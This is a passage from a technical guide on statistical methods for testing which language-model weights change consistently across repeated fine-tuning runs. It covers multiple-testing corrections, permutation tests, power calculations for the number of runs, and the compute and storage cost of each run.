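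Checkpoints from the same run agree because each one continues from the one before. If noise alone moves a weight and the learning rate is constant, the correlation between its changes after $s$ and $t$ steps ($s < t$) is about $\sqrt{s/t}$. For 900 and 1,000 steps, the correlation is 0.95, and the two changes have the same sign 90% of the time. Most weights would therefore appear consistent in a sign-flip test on six late checkpoints from one run, even if none of their changes had a part shared across runs.

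Some questions call for a unit other than the training run. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) applies a sign-flip test to problems, counting each problem once even when it appears in several tests. This shows whether an edit to one model helps on problems of that kind in general, but not whether repeating the editing process would produce an equally good edit.

| Question | Test | Main assumption | Smallest p-value |
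|---|---|---|---|
| Does a weight or group change in a shared direction? | Sign-flip over runs | Symmetric noise | 0.031 with 6 runs |
| Does one weight change in a shared direction, if few runs are available? | t-test | Normal noise | No limit |
| Does the change differ from a control with paired seeds? | Sign-flip over the differences | Labels are interchangeable within a pair | 0.031 with 6 pairs |
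| Does the change differ from a control with separate seeds? | Label permutation over runs | Both arms have the same distribution if there is no effect | 0.029 with 4 against 4 |
| Is the fine-tuned model further from its base than reruns are from each other? | Rerun band | The base is interchangeable with the reruns | 0.2 with 4 reruns |
| How uncertain is an average over runs? | t interval, or a bootstrap with many runs | Normal noise for the t interval | Not a test |
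| How uncertain is a result measured on test inputs? | Bootstrap over runs and inputs | Many independent runs and inputs | Depends on the number of resamples |
| Does one model's improvement extend to similar problems? | Sign-flip over problems | Independent problems with symmetric differences | 0.031 with 6 problems |

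## Correcting for billions of simultaneous tests

Weight A's p-value of 0.00005 is strong evidence if A is the only weight tested, but about 360,000 of 7 billion pure-noise weights would have a p-value at least that small. Particle physicists usually require a result five standard deviations from zero before they announce a discovery, according to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026). About 4,000 of 7 billion noise weights would meet even that standard.

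A correction for many tests limits one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the weights declared consistent. If a procedure always selects 20 weights and exactly one of them is always a false positive, its FDR is 5% but its FWER is 100%.

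### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With $m$ weights, a weight passes if its p-value is at most $0.05/m$. The expected number of false positives is then at most 0.05, so the probability of having any is also at most 0.05. This holds no matter how the weights depend on each other.

For 7 billion weights, the threshold is $7 \times 10^{-12}$. The smallest possible p-value from a sign-flip test with $n$ runs is $2^{1-n}$, so at least 39 runs are needed to get below that threshold. With 39 runs, a weight passes only if it moves in the same direction in all of them.

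The t-test has no such floor, but with five runs a weight would need a t statistic beyond ±957 to pass, whereas weight A's is only 18.4. A p-value that small would depend even more than weight A's does on the assumption that the noise is normal.

Grosso and colleagues point out that Bonferroni is too strict when tests are positively correlated. When tests are independent, it is only slightly too strict, because the exact threshold, given by the Šidák correction, is $0.0513/m$ instead of $0.05/m$. Any substantial improvement has to come from the correlations between weights or from a better statistic.

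### The max-statistic method

A test makes at least one false positive exactly when the largest statistic among the weights with no shared part exceeds the threshold. So it is enough to know how large that maximum gets by chance. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young proposed estimating this with permutations. For six runs and sign flips, their method works like this:

1. Compute the t statistic of every weight from the observed updates.
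2. Choose a pattern of signs, and flip the whole update of each run with a minus sign.
3. Recompute every t statistic and keep only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat for all 32 patterns. (There are 64, but a pattern and its mirror image give the same absolute values.)
5. The adjusted p-value of weight $j$ is the share of patterns whose largest value is at least $|t_j|$.

The count always includes the observed pattern, so with six runs the smallest adjusted p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, whether the model has a thousand weights or 7 billion. Six runs are therefore formally enough to reject at 0.05, while Bonferroni with sign flips needs 39 for 7 billion weights. The program reads all six updates but stores only one running maximum for each pattern.

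Neuroscientists use the same design. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* describes a test that flips each participant's entire curve of results over time and compares the observed values with the largest t over all time lags.

The test statistic must behave similarly for every weight whose changes have no part shared across runs. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler et al., 2014) makes this point about brain images, where the spread of an estimated effect differs between locations but the spread of a t statistic does not. The sum of a weight's changes works as well as t for testing a single weight, but it would be a poor choice here because the noisiest weights would set the threshold for all the others.

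*Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* gives two versions of Westfall and Young's method, one based on the largest statistic and one on the smallest p-value. The p-value version doesn't work here either. With six runs, about 1 in 32 noise weights has six matching signs under any given pattern of sign flips. With billions of weights, the smallest sign-flip p-value would therefore be 0.031 in every pattern, and every adjusted p-value would be 1.

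**The resulting threshold is very high.** With six runs, the t statistic of a noise weight has five degrees of freedom, and the probability of exceeding a large $t$ shrinks only as $1/t^5$. Among a billion independent noise weights, the largest t has a 5% chance of exceeding about 207. To reach 207, a weight needs an estimated SNR of 84. A weight as consistent as A, with an SNR of 8.2, would have a t of only 20. With only 32 patterns the requirement is even stricter, because the observed value must exceed the largest of 31 other maxima, which is typically around 240.

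Most of those huge values come from underestimated standard deviations, so pooling variances sharply lowers the threshold. The table gives the threshold for six runs and different values of $\nu_0$, the degrees of freedom that pooling adds in Smyth's method. The figures assume normal noise.

| Variance estimate | Degrees of freedom | Threshold, 1 billion weights | Threshold, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
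| Each weight's own | 5 | 207 | 305 |
| Pooled, $\nu_0 = 4$ | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Pooled, $\nu_0 = 20$ | 25 | 11 | 12 |
| Pooled, $\nu_0$ infinite | infinite | 6.6 | 6.9 |

A threshold of 6.6 requires an average change of 2.7 standard deviations, which is demanding but possible. For a billion weights, the threshold falls below 7 only if $\nu_0$ is about 200 or more, so the weights in a pool must have nearly equal true variances. That may be realistic for noise-dominated weights trained with Adam.

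The program should repeat the pooling for every sign pattern, so that the FWER stays below 5% even if Smyth's model of the variances is wrong, provided the noise is symmetric. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, which uses permutations on brain scans, treats this kind of smoothing as part of the definition of the statistic. A badly chosen pool still reduces the number of weights found, because noisy weights in a low-noise pool produce large statistics under many sign patterns and raise the threshold.

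Rounding can break the method. A weight saved in bf16 may move by exactly one step in all six runs, up in some and down in others. Under the sign-flip pattern that lines up its signs, the six changes are identical, so their variance is zero and the ordinary t is infinite. With millions of such weights, the maximum t is infinite under every pattern and no weight can pass. Pooled variances keep t finite.

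Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, consider tests that form separate blocks. In the extreme case, the tests in a block are perfectly dependent, and the correction only has to allow for the number of blocks. If a billion weights form rows of 4,096 and the tests within each row are perfectly dependent, there are about 244,000 effective tests. The threshold then falls from 207 to 39 with separate variances, but only from 6.6 to 5.2 with fully pooled ones. Pooling the variances therefore lowers the threshold far more than even perfect correlation within rows does.

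Meinshausen and colleagues prove that, as the number of tests grows, no other single-threshold method can do noticeably better while controlling the FWER. Their proof requires true effects to be rare compared with the number of blocks, and the largest block to be much smaller than the square root of that number. Rows of weights don't fit the second condition well, because each row is a block of 4,096 weights and the square root of 244,000 blocks is about 494. Controlling the FWER requires neither condition.

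### Benjamini–Hochberg

Avoiding even one false positive among billions of tests is often stricter than the purpose requires. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR instead. For a target of 5%:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and call them $p_{(1)}, p_{(2)}, \dots, p_{(m)}$.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $0.05\,k/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,k/m$.
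4. Declare the weights with the $k$ smallest p-values consistent. If no $k$ qualifies, declare none.

Suppose there are ten weights and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.016, 0.019 and 0.12. Their limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The fourth p-value is the largest one within its limit, so the procedure selects the four weights with the smallest p-values. This includes the third weight, although its p-value of 0.016 is above its own limit of 0.015. Bonferroni would select only the first weight.

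If every weight with a p-value up to $p$ passes, at most about $mp$ noise weights pass. If $k$ weights pass, the false share is at most about $mp/k$. The procedure's limits select the longest list of weights that keeps this bound below 5%.

The procedure is stricter when fewer other weights look consistent. In a model with 7 billion weights, weight A would make the list if at least 7.2 million weights had p-values no larger than its own. Noise would account for about 360,000 of those, or 5%.

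### The smallest p-value sets a minimum length for the list

For the procedure to select $k$ weights, even the smallest possible sign-flip p-value must be within the limit, $2^{1-n} \le 0.05\,k/m$, so

$$\frac{k}{m} \ge \frac{2^{1-n}}{0.05} = 20 \times 2^{1-n}$$

The list must contain at least this share of all the weights, or it will be empty:

| Runs | Smallest p-value | Minimum share of weights selected | In a model with 7 billion weights |
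|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | impossible | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 62.5% | 4.4 billion |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 15.6% | 1.1 billion |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 3.9% | 273 million |
| 12 | 0.00049 | 1.0% | 68 million |
| 20 | 0.0000019 | 0.004% | 267,000 |

With six runs, only weights that move in the same direction in all six have a p-value below 0.05, and 62.5% of all weights would have to do so for any to pass the correction. In pure noise, 3.1% would. If every weight had an SNR of 0.5, which a cosine of 0.2 could mean, about 11% would. Ten runs would not be enough for these weights either, because only 2.5% would have ten matching signs. None would pass, even though every weight has a shared part.

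Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, ran into this limit with only 45 tests per family, one for each pair of image classes. Majhi trained image classifiers and tested whether the pairs became easier to tell apart inside the network from one checkpoint to the next. Each test flipped signs over eight separate sets of images, so the smallest possible p-value was 2/256, or 0.0078. By the formula above, Benjamini–Hochberg can select nothing in a family unless at least 8 of the 45 tests pass together. This was a mild restriction because many pairs did separate at the same time. It would be more severe if only one weight in a thousand changed consistently, because few tests would then pass together.

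Two methods can give smaller p-values without more runs, but each needs an extra assumption. A t-test assumes normal noise. The other method pools the flipped statistics from all weights. With six runs and a billion weights, the 31 other sign patterns give 31 billion t statistics, and the share of them at least as large as $|t_j|$ can serve as the p-value of weight $j$. This assumes that every weight's t has the same distribution when there is no shared part. Winkler and colleagues call the corresponding assumption for brain images "untenable and often invalid". The assumption is safer within one matrix than across a whole model, and a researcher can test it by comparing the flipped statistics of different groups of rows.

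### Weights that move together

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent. It also holds under a form of positive dependence in which a small p-value for one null weight never makes larger p-values more likely for the other weights.

Weights are clearly not independent. Zhu and colleagues found stripes of changed weights both between and within attention heads, and Llama and Mistral models have similar stripes. But the stripes don't show the direction of each change, so they aren't enough to establish whether the noise in neighbouring weights is positively dependent. Majhi assumes positive dependence for the 45 class pairs without proving it, and anyone who applies the procedure to weights would have to do the same.

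The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction controls the FDR under any dependence. It divides every limit by

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m \approx \ln m + 0.58$$

which is about 23 for 7 billion weights. Running it at 5% is the same as running Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.2%. It also makes the minimum list 23 times as long. With sign-flip p-values, ten runs would have to select 91% of all the weights and twelve runs 23%, while nine or fewer could never select any.

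In Majhi's families of 45 tests, the divisor is 4.4 and the minimum rises from 8 to 31. Of the 2,707 changes that Benjamini–Hochberg selected out of 12,375, only 254 survived, all from the first training epoch. A smaller group of changes late in training disappeared. Majhi reports both results, so readers can see that, of the early and late changes, only the late ones depend on the assumption.

Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, used the stricter correction from the start. They tested 6,320 possible connections between 80 neurons of a small worm at each time lag, with an FDR of 10%. They did not know how the tests depended on each other, because the p-values came from overlapping stretches of the same recordings and from one shared model. With 6,320 tests the divisor is 9.3, so the correction is less severe than with a divisor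 of 23.

Dependence causes another problem that neither procedure solves. The FDR is an average over imagined repeats of the whole experiment. If the noise is correlated across a row of 4,096 weights, a single chance fluctuation can add thousands of false positives. The share of discoveries that are false might then be close to zero in most repeats and far above 5% in a few, and one set of runs isn't enough to tell which case applies. The max-statistic method doesn't have this problem because it limits the probability of getting any false positives.

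### Estimating the null distribution from the bulk

Correlated noise can also change the whole distribution of the statistics. In one set of runs, the t statistics of noise weights may all be somewhat too large or too small together, even if each weight follows the textbook distribution over many repeats. Bradley Efron proposed estimating the null distribution from the data instead, and Meinshausen and colleagues mention the idea as another approach to dependent tests. Applied to weights, it has four steps:

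1. Convert each t statistic to the z-score with the same tail probability. For noise weights, these should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Plot a histogram of the z-scores.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the middle of the histogram, for example by matching its quartiles.
4. Compute p-values from the fitted distribution, the empirical null.

If the fitted standard deviation is 1.3, a weight with a z-score of 5 is 3.8 fitted standard deviations from zero, so its p-value rises from 0.0000006 to 0.0001.

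This works if nearly all the weight changes are noise, so that the middle of the histogram shows what noise looks like. That assumption is often reasonable in genetics, because most genes have nothing to do with a given disease. It may not hold in fine-tuning, because weight decay and general features of the text can give almost every weight a small change that is shared across runs. The middle of the histogram then contains signal as well as noise.

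Suppose the ratio $\mu_j/\sigma_j$ varies over the weights like a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. With ten runs and well-estimated variances, the z-scores have a variance of $1 + 10 \times 0.25 = 3.5$, or a standard deviation of 1.87. Their histogram is normal, so you can't tell from its shape that the extra width comes from shared changes. A weight with an SNR of 2 typically has a z-score of 6.3. The ordinary null gives this a p-value of about $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$, but the empirical null gives 0.0007. Adding runs hardly helps, because the bulk widens along with the z-score, and this weight stays within about 4 fitted standard deviations of zero however many runs there are.

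The empirical null then changes the hypothesis, so a small p-value means that the weight's shared part is large compared with those of most other weights, not just that the weight has one. That may be the more useful finding, as long as the researcher reports it in those terms.

The cross-run cosine helps distinguish the two explanations. It would be about 0.2 in this example, but would average zero if there were only correlated noise. Flipping the signs of some runs' updates also helps. If the histogram is wider for the observed updates than under every other sign pattern, the runs' updates have a component in common.

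A researcher can instead set a minimum SNR in advance and test against that, rather than using the bulk to define what counts as small. With ten runs, a minimum SNR of 0.5 corresponds to a z-score of 1.6. The weight with a z-score of 6.3 is 4.7 above that minimum, which gives a p-value of about 0.000001.

*Simultaneous false discovery rate control in location families* (Gao, Hu and Zhao, 2026) extends Benjamini–Hochberg to enforce several FDR limits at once, each for a different effect size. For each test, the method computes a p-value against every chosen effect size, divides each by the FDR allowed at that size, and takes the largest result. It then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to these values with a target of 1. In data on 3,170 genes from breast tumours, a single limit allowing 10% of the selected genes to have no effect in the expected direction gave 350 genes. Adding one limit for genes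 whose expression differed by less than 5% and another for genes that differed by at least 5% in the wrong direction reduced the list to 319.

Gao and colleagues also prove that the ordinary procedure limits the share of selected tests whose effects are small, though the limit loosens as the definition of "small" widens. Their proof assumes independent tests, so the limit is at best a guide for weights.

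### Testing rows, heads or matrices

Testing fewer units also reduces the correction. Altaf measured the 168 attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, seven in each of 24 layers. Together they hold about 358 million weights. The table gives the minimum number of runs at which a Bonferroni-corrected sign-flip test can reject the null hypothesis, for units of different sizes.

| Unit | Number in Qwen2.5-0.5B | Runs needed |
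|---|---|---|
| Single weights | 358 million | 34 |
| Rows | 304,128 | 24 |
| Attention heads | 336 | 14 |
| Matrices | 168 | 13 |
| Layers | 24 | 10 |

The max-statistic method needs only six runs for any of these, but it requires a statistic that is comparable between large and small units. The squared length of the summed update isn't, because it grows with the size of the unit. One that works is

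$$z_g = \frac{\sum_{i<k} d_i \cdot d_k}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<k} (d_i \cdot d_k)^2}}$$

where $d_i$ is the part of run $i$'s update that lies in unit $g$. The denominator is the standard deviation of the numerator over all sign patterns, so flipping signs doesn't change it and the size of the unit cancels. With six runs there are 15 pairs, and $z_g$ can't exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.9. It gets there when all 15 dot products are equal and positive. In a large matrix whose noise is spread over many directions, even a modest shared part brings $z_g$ close to that limit, while noise alone rarely does.

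Altaf resampled whole layers because matrices in the same layer are dependent. That dependence causes no problem here because every flip applies to the whole model.

Before looking at the results, the researcher should choose units that follow the network's structure. Changed weights form stripes, which suggests using the same rows and columns as for pooling variances. An attention head combines rows and columns, since it has its own block of rows in the query matrix and of columns in the output matrix.

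A significant unit contains some shared change, but the test doesn't show which weights share it, and it can miss a change confined to a few weights. For example, if 1,000 of the 4.4 million weights in one of the model's largest matrices have an SNR of 2 and the rest are noise of the same size, the expected cosine between two runs is about 0.0009. With 10,000 effective weights, the average cosine over all 15 pairs from six runs has an error of about 0.0026, so the matrix would look like noise. A test on single weights with fully pooled variances would find about 65 of the 1,000.

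The opposite outcome is at least as likely with whole matrices. If fine-tuning has some general effect everywhere, all 168 matrices may pass, and the researcher will have learned very little from the test. The cosine of each matrix, or a test of the difference from a control arm, would then be more informative.

### Which error rate to control

Grosso and colleagues recommend controlling the FDR when screening for candidates to study further, where some false positives are acceptable, and the FWER when making a final claim, where the aim is to avoid any false positives. By the same reasoning, a researcher who wants to publish the positions of particular weights should control the FWER. Controlling the FDR is enough if the list will be used as a whole, for example to reset all the selected weights to their starting values and measure what the model loses.

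A researcher could also use the two in sequence, screening all the weights on one set of runs, picking 1,000 candidates, and testing only those on new runs. Bonferroni then requires a p-value of at most 0.00005. With fully pooled variances, this lowers the threshold from 6.9 to 4.1 in a model with 7 billion weights. With sign-flip p-values, the second stage alone would need 16 runs.

The number of tests should include every search the researcher made. Someone who searched four checkpoints of each of three recipes, but lists the results of only one search, ran twelve times as many tests as the final list reflects. Grosso and colleagues ask physicists to state which searches a corrected p-value covers, because readers can't judge the correction otherwise. Counting all twelve searches raises the threshold only from 6.9 to 7.2 with fully pooled variances and 7 billion weights.

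An FDR of 5% can still leave many errors. If a researcher selects 100 million weights out of 7 billion, about 5 million of them are false on average. Those close to the cutoff are more likely to be false than those at the top of the list. The 5% also applies only to the list as a whole, not to any part of it picked out later. The p-value cutoff for such a list is about 0.0007, so a matrix of a million weights with no change shared across runs would still contribute about 700 false selections.

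## Choosing the number of runs within a compute budget

The number of runs a study needs depends on how consistent the weight changes are across runs and how strict the test is. A small pilot can estimate the consistency, and the intended claim determines the strictness. Researchers can then check whether the compute budget covers that many runs.

### From a signal-to-noise ratio to a number of runs

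Suppose a weight has a true SNR of $\delta$, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is known. The mean of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the mean divided by its standard error averages $\delta\sqrt n$ and has a standard deviation of 1. A test detects the weight when this ratio exceeds a threshold $z_\alpha$. The probability of that is $\Phi(\delta\sqrt n - z_\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting it equal to the desired power and solving for $n$ gives

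$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

A two-sided test at 0.05 has $z_\alpha = 1.96$, and 80% power gives $z_{\text{power}} = 0.84$. The square of their sum is 7.85, so detecting a change in a weight with an SNR of 1 takes about 8 runs, and halving the SNR quadruples that number.

If $\sigma$ is also estimated from the same runs, the t-test's higher threshold requires a few more runs. Adding $z_\alpha^2/2$ to the formula approximates this increase well. At a significance level of 0.05 it adds about two runs, so the weight with an SNR of 1 needs ten. The correction is slightly too small when the number of runs is very low. For SNRs of 2 and 3 it gives 4 and 3 runs, but the exact t-test needs 5 and 4.

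Testing billions of weights raises $z_\alpha$. For the false discovery rate (FDR), the threshold depends on how many weights have a shared part. Suppose 5% of them do, all with the same SNR, and the test finds 80% of those. At a p-value threshold of $\alpha$, the list then contains 4% of all weights plus false positives amounting to $0.95\alpha$. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% sets $\alpha$ to 0.05 times the share of weights on the list:

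$$\alpha = 0.05\,(0.04 + 0.95\alpha) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = 0.0021$$

That corresponds to $z_\alpha = 3.08$, and the formula becomes $n \approx 15.3/\delta^2$. Rarer signals need only moderately more runs. If 0.1% of the weights had a shared part, the numerator would be 24. With a Bonferroni correction over 7 billion weights, $z_\alpha$ is 6.85 and $n \approx 59.2/\delta^2$.

The table gives the number of runs needed for 80% power.

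| SNR | One preregistered weight, own variance | 5% FDR, own variances | 5% FDR, pooled variances | Bonferroni over 7 billion, pooled variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 | 67 | 62 | 237 |
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 16 | 60 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

Pooling variance estimates across weights matters most when there are few runs. If the variance were estimated separately for each weight, a Bonferroni-corrected test at an SNR of 2 would need about 35 runs instead of 15. The pooled columns assume all weights in a pool have nearly the same $\sigma$.

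The low run counts also assume normally distributed noise. Sign-flip tests still need at least 6 runs for one weight, 39 with Bonferroni correction and 10 for the FDR columns.

With a control arm, each arm needs twice as many runs, and $\delta$ becomes the difference between the two arms' means divided by $\sigma$. If the runs are paired and a weight's changes within a pair have correlation $\rho$, the factor is $2(1-\rho)$ instead of 2.

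### The same cosine can mean 12 runs or 237

Suppose a pilot finds a cross-run cosine of 0.2, which corresponds to an average squared SNR of 0.25. The cosine doesn't determine the SNR of the weights that the study is meant to find, and the researcher needs that SNR to look up a number of runs.

If the signal is the same in every weight, each weight has an SNR of 0.5, and a Bonferroni-corrected test needs 237 runs. If the signal instead lies entirely in 5% of the weights, with equal noise everywhere, those weights have a squared SNR of 0.25/0.05 = 5, or an SNR of about 2.2, and 12 runs are enough.

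Controlling the FDR narrows the gap between the concentrated and even cases. The concentrated case needs four runs. In the even case, every weight has a shared part, so there are no false positives to exclude, and the procedure sets a threshold of 0.04, which requires 34 runs. But a list of nearly all the weights would be of little use, so a researcher who found such an even signal would do better to test larger units, such as whole matrices.

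### Estimating how concentrated the signal is

Four pilot runs can distinguish these cases. First divide every change by the pooled standard deviation of its matrix, and call the result $x_{ij}$. For one weight, the product of the values from two different runs averages $\delta_j^2$, for the same reason that the cross-run cosine works. The product of the values from four different runs averages $\delta_j^4$. Averaging both products over all $m$ weights gives

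$$Q_2 = \frac1m\sum_j x_{1j}x_{2j}, \qquad Q_4 = \frac1m\sum_j x_{1j}x_{2j}x_{3j}x_{4j}$$

With four runs, $Q_2$ can be an average over all six pairs. Two ratios then summarise the signal:

$$\delta_{\text{plan}}^2 = \frac{Q_4}{Q_2}, \qquad f = \frac{Q_2^2}{Q_4}$$

If a fraction of the weights have the same nonzero SNR and the rest have an SNR of zero, $f$ is that fraction and $\delta_{\text{plan}}$ is their SNR. In the even case above, $Q_2$ is 0.25 and $Q_4$ is 0.0625, so $f$ is 1 and $\delta_{\text{plan}}$ is 0.5. In the concentrated case, $Q_4$ is 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, so $f$ is 0.05 and $\delta_{\text{plan}}$ is 2.2.

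The fourfold product is extremely noisy for a single weight, but averaging over many weights greatly reduces the noise. With 10,000 effective weights, the error of $Q_4$ in the even case would be about 0.016. This is a quarter of its value, 0.0625, but tiny compared with the difference between 0.0625 and 1.25. Small matrices may have too few effective weights for this, in which case it is better to combine matrices of the same kind from several layers.

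Real signals are probably less tidy than either case, and $Q_4$ depends most on the strongest weights. Suppose 1% of the weights hold half of the total squared SNR and the other 99% hold the rest. The strong weights then have an SNR of 3.5 and the weak ones 0.36. The ratios give an $f$ of 0.04 and a $\delta_{\text{plan}}$ of 2.5, which suggests 10 runs for Bonferroni. Ten runs would find nearly all of the strong weights but almost none of the weak ones, which would need about 470 runs. So $\delta_{\text{plan}}$ is a guide to finding the strongest weights, and a study with few runs shouldn't describe the weights it missed as noise.

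Unequal noise within a pool also distorts both ratios. A histogram of the variances, like the one used earlier to choose the pools, helps show when the noise is unequal.

### Why pilots can mislead

Colas and colleagues set out a standard procedure for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, in which a pilot study and a power calculation come before the main experiment. In their example, five pilot seeds per algorithm gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with a p-value of 0.1. From the pilot's standard deviations, they calculated that five seeds per algorithm would miss a difference of that size 51% of the time and ten would miss it 19% of the time. With ten seeds per algorithm, the p-value was 0.0037.

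They then show that a standard deviation estimated from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and that underestimates of 40% are not unusual. In one of their examples, an error of that size leads a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more runs in the main experiment than the formula suggests.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had only three seeds of their 35-billion-weight model, and the seeds' scores on a Greek benchmark had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. For 90% power at the 5% level, they calculated that detecting their largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both counts exceeded their compute budget. The counts are also very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the standard deviation ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. At those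 limits, the same formula gives 3 and about 400 seeds per arm for the larger effect.

Other measurements on the same three models needed no such calculation. The median length of their reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words, compared with about 1,010 for the base model, so a single run would have shown the difference.

A pilot of four or five runs can be enough to plan a study of weight changes, because each run gives millions of deviations per matrix from which to estimate a pooled variance. It is not enough if the study also compares benchmark scores, because each run gives only one number per benchmark. The scores will usually determine how many runs such a study needs.

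### What too few replicates miss

Biologists have measured this directly for genes. Schurch, Schofield and colleagues (2016), in *How many biological replicates are needed in an RNA-seq experiment*, grew 48 cultures of ordinary yeast and 48 of a mutant, and measured the activity of 7,126 genes in each. They discarded poor samples, which left 42 ordinary and 44 mutant cultures. They ran 11 statistical programs on all the remaining samples to find the genes that differed, then reran them on random subsets to see how many of those genes each program still found.

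With three replicates per condition, nine of the 11 programs found only 20% to 40% of the genes whose activity changed, but about 85% of those whose activity changed more than fourfold. Finding 85% of all the changed genes took more than 20 replicates, and 26 with one popular program. The same nine programs kept their false discovery rate at about 5% or lower throughout, so the lists from small experiments were mostly correct but very incomplete.

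Schurch and colleagues recommend at least six replicates per condition, and at least 12 if finding most of the changed genes matters. Those numbers may be too low for weights, because the yeast cultures were unusually alike. Correlations between replicates were above 0.97, whereas cross-run cosines for LoRA updates can be 0.2 or lower. The yeast data were also closer to the even case than to the concentrated one, since most programs found that 60% to 75% of the genes had changed. In such data, more replicates keep adding small effects to the list of detected changes.

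### What a run costs

Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For a model with 7 billion weights and 10 million tokens, the total is

$$6 \times (7\times10^9) \times 10^7 = 4.2\times10^{17}$$

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same rule, counting only the weights active for each token. It leaves out the core attention calculation, which accounted for about 2% of the total in its pretraining.

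Processors rarely reach their advertised speed. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports that a 6-billion-weight model trained at about 45,000 tokens per second on four H100 graphics processors. By the 6-operation rule, that is $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second per processor. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 21% of peak speed on a newer processor, the B300, which works out to $4.7\times10^{14}$ operations per second. At $4\times10^{14}$, the example run takes 1,050 seconds, or about 18 minutes.

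A carefully tuned program can be about twice as fast. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a benchmark page for its training software, lists 18,618 tokens per second per H100 for fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model. That result uses 8-bit arithmetic, so anyone relying on it should check that the program still accumulates the weights in 32 bits. Cheaper hardware also works for short runs. According to *LLMQ* (2025), which describes a low-precision training program, a consumer RTX 4090 can fine-tune a 7-billion-weight Llama model for two passes over a set of school mathematics problems in about half an hour.

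The cloud provider Nebius charged $4.50 per hour for an on-demand H100 in November 2026, according to its *AI Cloud pricing* list. At that price, the example run costs $1.31 and 40 runs cost about $52. Prices vary widely. Nebius charged $3.85 until October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and a market index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $2.80 in March 2026. The table uses the November list price and assumes the same speed for every model.

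| Weights | One run on 10 million tokens | 40 runs | Cost of 40 runs | One 32-bit update | Storing 40 updates for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.3 minutes | 50 minutes | $4 | 2 GB | $1 |
| 7 billion | 18 minutes | 12 hours | $52 | 28 GB | $15 |
| 70 billion | 2.9 hours | 117 hours | $525 | 280 GB | $153 |

The times are in processor-hours, and training larger models requires several processors at once. The 32-bit weights, gradients and two Adam averages of a 7-billion-weight model already take 112 GB, more than the 80 GB of a standard H100. An 8-bit optimiser, which Altaf used, saves 42 GB of that.

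Startup takes a larger share of the time in a short run than in a long one. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that warming up after restarts cut average utilisation from 21% to 18%. Training all the replicates in one process and reloading the starting weights from memory between them avoids some of this startup time.

Short runs also suit preemptible machines, which the provider can take back at any time. Nebius offers preemptible H100s from $0.79 per hour, and an interruption wastes at most 18 minutes of work. Repeating an interrupted run doesn't bias the results, because interruptions don't depend on how the weights changed.

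**Storage.** Keeping 40 updates of a 7-billion-weight model takes 1.1 TB. At Nebius's standard rate of $0.0147 per GiB per month, storing them for four months costs more than the training that produced them. Keeping only the two running totals of Welford's algorithm takes 56 GB but rules out sign-flip tests and cross-run cosines.

A better way to save storage is to subtract the starting weights in 32 bits first and then round the *difference* to bf16. This halves the file size, and the rounding error is at most 0.4% of the change, which is negligible unless the SNR is in the hundreds.

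**Reinforcement learning** runs usually cost far more, because the model must write many long answers and then train on them. Suppose a 7-billion-weight model trains for 300 steps, each on 512 answers of 4,000 tokens. Training on those 614 million tokens would take about 18 hours on one H100 and cost $81, more than all 40 short runs combined. Generating the answers would add to this, and the training processors may have to wait for them. Dozens of replicates are therefore realistic for most small teams in supervised fine-tuning, but not in reinforcement learning at this scale.

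### How many runs studies have used

Studies of what fine-tuning changes inside a model have mostly used two to five runs, and sets of 15 or 50 are rare. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026), for example, used three seeds for some of its preference-training runs on a 1-billion-weight model, varying only the data order.

The table, calculated by solving the formula for SNR, gives the smallest SNR that each number of runs would detect with 80% power if the variances were pooled.

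| Runs | Used by | One preregistered weight | 5% FDR, 5% of weights with signal | Bonferroni over 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Altaf | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | *What a Weight Update Buys* | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 4 | Chen and colleagues | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 5 | Jang and colleagues, most settings | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 15 | *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* | 0.72 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
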